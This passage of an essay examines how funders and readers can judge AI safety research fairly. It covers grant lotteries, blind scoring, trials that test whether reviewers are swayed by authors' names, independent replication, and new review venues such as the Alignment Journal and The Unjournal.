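Reviewing takes 82 hours in total if each reading takes half an hour, each discussion among three reviewers takes 15 minutes, and two people spend 20 minutes on each feasibility check. If everyone's time costs $100 an hour, that is $8,200, or less than 1 per cent of the money the funder gives away.

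A lottery wastes little information if the tied group is narrow. Under these assumptions, a proposal that scores 0.3 higher than another has only a 63 per cent chance of being better. Funding the five highest scorers in the tied group, instead of drawing lots, would raise the expected quality of those grants by about 0.03 points. If the funder had treated everything from 3.2 to 3.8 as a tie, the top proposal in the group would have had a 75 per cent chance of being better than the bottom one, and a lottery would have been harder to defend.

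In return for that small loss, the lottery prevents the panel from settling close cases by reputation. Losing applicants also know they missed out by chance, which may make them more likely to apply again. The lottery is also a better natural experiment than the Dutch funding line, because chance actually decides who wins. But with only a few tied proposals a year, it would take a long time to learn much from comparing winners with losers.

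Drawing lots can't correct scores that were already biased, since those scores decide who gets into the draw. *Inefficiency and inequity of the law review submission system* (Topaz, 2026) finds a similar limit in a simulation of American law reviews, whose student editors rely heavily on authors' institutions. Assigning articles to journals through a central matching system raised the correlation between an article's quality and its journal's rank from 0.45 to 0.79. Authors from prestigious institutions still got markedly better placements for articles of comparable quality, because the editors' preferences hadn't changed.

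The procedure suits open calls for small and medium grants. It poorly suits grants like the one to Resolution, where the people are a large part of the plan. Even then, two or three outsiders could score the research plan without being told whose it was, although they might guess. Scoring needn't add much delay, because three people can each read a two-page plan in an afternoon. A funder that accepts applications all year can't rank them in batches, but it can compare each blind score with a fixed minimum.

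### Testing whether names change decisions

A funder can measure its own status bias by randomly deciding which reviewers see the names. Suppose that 35 per cent of blind readings of proposals from famous labs end in a recommendation to fund, and that seeing the name raises this to 50 per cent. The number of readings needed in each group, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is roughly

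7.85 × (0.35 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.15² ≈ 167.

A slightly more careful formula gives 170. The rise multiplies the odds of approval by about 1.9, so this test could detect an effect a little smaller than the one found for top companies at WSDM. Smaller effects and less tidy designs need far more readings.

| Situation | Readings needed per group |
|---|---|
| Approval rises from 35% to 50% | 170 |
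| The same rise, but all three readings of a proposal are in the same group | 265 |
| The same rise, but 22% of blind reviewers recognise the applicant | 280 |
| Approval rises from 35% to 45% | 375 |
| Approval rises from 35% to 40% | 1,470 |

The figure in the second row is larger because three opinions of one proposal aren't independent. The funder can avoid this problem by showing the name to some reviewers of each proposal and hiding it from others, so that both groups judge the same work. The third row uses the rate at which reviewers identified applicants in the NIH experiment.

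These numbers apply only to proposals from famous labs. If half the applicants in the worked example came from such labs, each round would produce 60 readings of their proposals, and the funder would need almost six rounds to reach 340. Several funders could reach that number sooner by pooling their data. They should also run the test on outsiders' proposals, because seeing any name might make reviewers more generous. Showing that names help labs more than outsiders requires roughly twice as many readings in each group.

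Experimenting on real applicants may seem unfair to those whose names some reviewers see. The funder can address this by basing grants on the blind scores alone and using the named readings only for the test, though it then has to pay for the extra readings.

To find out whether the blind or the named scores are more accurate, the funder would have to compare both with how the projects turned out, such as whether another team could reproduce the main result.

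### Checking instead of trusting

Once a project has produced results, a funder can pay someone to check them. The cheapest check is to rerun the authors' code, which catches mistakes in the analysis. A separate team can instead rebuild the experiment from the written description, which costs more but also shows whether the result depended on choices the authors never mentioned. When only a company has the models or the data, an outsider with access has to audit the work.

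Papers in the field seem to appear before anyone outside the team has checked their claims. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers for five practices. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The 95 per cent interval for that share runs from 0 to 27.8 per cent. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results.

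Navaie was the only coder, and a fuller study of at least 30 papers with two coders is under way. The measure also misses most replications, because other teams usually replicate a paper after it comes out, too late for the paper to cite them. So the pilot is decent evidence that authors rarely arrange an independent check before publishing, but it can't show how many of these claims somebody checked later.

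Navaie also proposes a rubric for safety papers with eight principles, including openness about data and code, full reporting of failures, independent verification, attempts to break the result, and a structured list of uncertainties. A paper gets 0, 1 or 2 on each, and doubtful cases get the lower score. Scorers may use only the paper and the material it links to. They may not infer good practice from the authors' reputation, and "available on request" doesn't count as sharing.

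In a trial on eight influential papers, a second coder scored three of them and gave the same score as the first in 83 per cent of 24 cases. That agreement is high, but it is easier to agree on whether a paper has a public code archive than on whether its idea is good. The published averages for independent verification were 0.75 for papers on learning from human preferences and 1 for the single papers on interpretability and robustness, which don't match Navaie's conclusion that it scored near zero in every group. However, a paper can get a 1 for strong internal checks alone.

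Navaie acknowledges that the rubric measures visible practices, which may not reflect quality. It might also reward prestige indirectly, because a lab can more easily afford an outside audit and well-kept archives than a student can. Navaie suggests setting lighter requirements for exploratory work and giving money and computing power to researchers who lack them. A funder could reasonably use the rubric to decide which claims it can rely on without trusting the authors, but not to rank papers by merit.

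People usually object to sharing everything because it could reveal commercial secrets or dangerous details. Navaie answers this by proposing four levels of disclosure: full release, release with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. Authors who hold something back would have to say what they are withholding, why, and when they will reconsider.

Navaie proposes that funders spend 5 to 10 per cent of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims, which would be $50,000 to $100,000 in the worked example. Navaie also wants a lottery to decide which important claims are independently checked, so that labs can't steer the checkers away from weak results. If two of the ten funded projects contained a serious error, thoroughly checking two projects at random would have a 38 per cent chance of finding at least one of the errors, and checking four would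 have a 67 per cent chance. Random selection also gives a fairer estimate of how common errors are than checking only controversial papers.

Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. A more basic difficulty, according to Cotra, is that companies don't usually make claims about risk in a form that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. An evaluator can't do much to check a claim that a model is "well aligned". Funders can avoid this problem in their own grants by having applicants state in advance which result would count against their main claim.

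### Publishing the reasons for a verdict

Most readers never see what a paper's reviewers thought of it. They learn only that a conference accepted it, so they may judge the paper by the conference's prestige. The Alignment Journal plans to publish a reviewer's abstract alongside the authors' own for every paper it accepts. In a trial at the ODYSSEY conference, reviewers were instructed to describe a paper's deficiencies instead of calling it weak, so that readers could judge for themselves without relying on anyone's reputation. One reviewer described a paper's main result as a "fairly straightforward extension of known results" but still thought it useful.

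Authors can ask for changes to the reviewer's abstract and withdraw the paper if they don't get them. This gives them some power to soften the abstract, although the organisers saw very little conflict at ODYSSEY. Readers also don't learn why the journal rejected a paper.

The journal pays its reviewers. Under one possible scale, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, double that for an excellent review, another $100 for each week the review is early, and $300 for writing the abstract. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, submitted a week early, would earn $600. The founders expect to spend about $3,000 a paper. They acknowledge that payment could lead to arguments over what counts as excellent, tempt editors to reward their friends, and look odd to other academics. Many government employees, including staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, couldn't accept the money.

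The Alignment Journal judges papers on correctness, insight and value. To count as valuable, a paper has to be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. The journal normally declines benchmarks, tests of models' abilities without a theoretical advance, and interpretability findings without a formal claim about what they can establish, so it will be little help in judging much of the experimental work that labs publish. Its advisers include Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Tsimerman, so it starts with a good deal of prestige from their reputations.

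MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that anyone could submit. The journal's home page then listed four papers under review.

Every submission must already be public as a preprint with its authors' names on it, so the review isn't double-blind. This rule is defensible because many alignment researchers post preprints anyway, readers get the results without waiting, and blinding protects outsiders poorly when lab papers are easy to recognise. But the rule also removes whatever protection blinding offers authors whom reviewers wouldn't have recognised, and names made a very large difference in the experiment with Vernon Smith's paper.

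Researchers can nominate themselves as reviewers, so authors' names could also affect who reviews which paper, as they did in that experiment. The Alignment Journal reduces this risk by listing papers under review by title and abstract only, although anyone can find the preprint by searching for the title. With little extra work, it could also give reviewers a copy without names and ask them not to search for the preprint until they had submitted a first score.

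The journal keeps reviewers anonymous until it accepts a paper, then publishes their names by default. This should encourage careful reviews. It might also discourage a junior reviewer from criticising a powerful author, since the author will learn the reviewer's name if the journal accepts the paper.

The Unjournal separates evaluation from publication by paying evaluators to assess work that is already public. Its *Guidelines for evaluators* gives authors two weeks to respond before the evaluation appears. The Unjournal usually publishes unfavourable evaluations too, so readers can learn what is wrong with a paper as well as which papers passed.

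Evaluators rate several aspects of the work, including its methods and relevance. According to The Unjournal's *For research authors*, they also predict which tier of journal will publish the paper and say which tier should. The gap between these answers roughly measures how far an evaluator expects the paper's journal tier to differ from the tier it deserves. If evaluators expected famous authors' papers to be published well above the tier they deserved, and unknown authors' papers below it, that would suggest status bias. But evaluators can see the authors' names, so their view of what a paper deserves may also be biased.

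Evaluators can sign their reports or stay anonymous. The Unjournal's *Policies/issues discussion* notes that signed reviewers may flatter powerful authors or fear punishment from them, and that people seem reluctant to give less than full marks. It suggests comparing signed and anonymous reviews in a randomised trial, which would also be useful for the Alignment Journal. Evaluators have so far distinguished at least somewhat between the questions they score. In The Unjournal's *Unjournal data update*, none of 95 evaluations gave the same score on every question.

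The Unjournal also planned to commission evaluations of work by the most prestigious authors without waiting for them to submit it, according to its *Open, reliable, and useful evaluation*. This exposes famous papers to more criticism but doesn't help good papers by unknown authors.

The Unjournal mostly covers economics and other social science. It has evaluated some work on AI governance and catastrophic risk, but its *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026) said in April that the organization hadn't yet settled on a strategy for the area, and asked how to avoid duplicating the Alignment Journal. For now, neither The Unjournal nor the Alignment Journal publishes evaluations of ordinary experimental safety papers.

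### A routine for one reader and one paper

A single reader can use most of the same ideas in about an hour.

1. Cover the authors' names and affiliations, or have someone send the paper without them. If you already know who wrote it, make a note of that.
2. Write down the central claim in one sentence, along with a result that would count against it. If you can't think of one, the claim may be too vague to test.
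3. Find the experiment or step in the argument that the claim depends on most. Spend half the hour on it, looking for another explanation of the result.
4. Score the paper for correctness, for what it taught you and for usefulness, and note how confident you are in each score.
5. Look for shared code, a replication or an outside audit, and check whether it covers the central claim or only a side result.
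6. Look at the names. Ask what they tell you about the parts you couldn't check, and whether the authors' employer gains from the conclusion. Adjust your scores once, and write down by how much.
7. Read other people's opinions last, and try to find out which of them had read the paper.

An hour is too long to spend on every paper, so it makes sense to do this only for papers that will affect a grant, a job or a research plan. To avoid always choosing famous work, a reader could also pick one paper a month at random from those with a promising title and no familiar author.

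The routine also works badly for readers who can't follow the method. They will have to rely on the authors' reputation or an expert's opinion, which is reasonable, but they should say so when they recommend the paper. Otherwise the next person may count their recommendation as an independent judgment.
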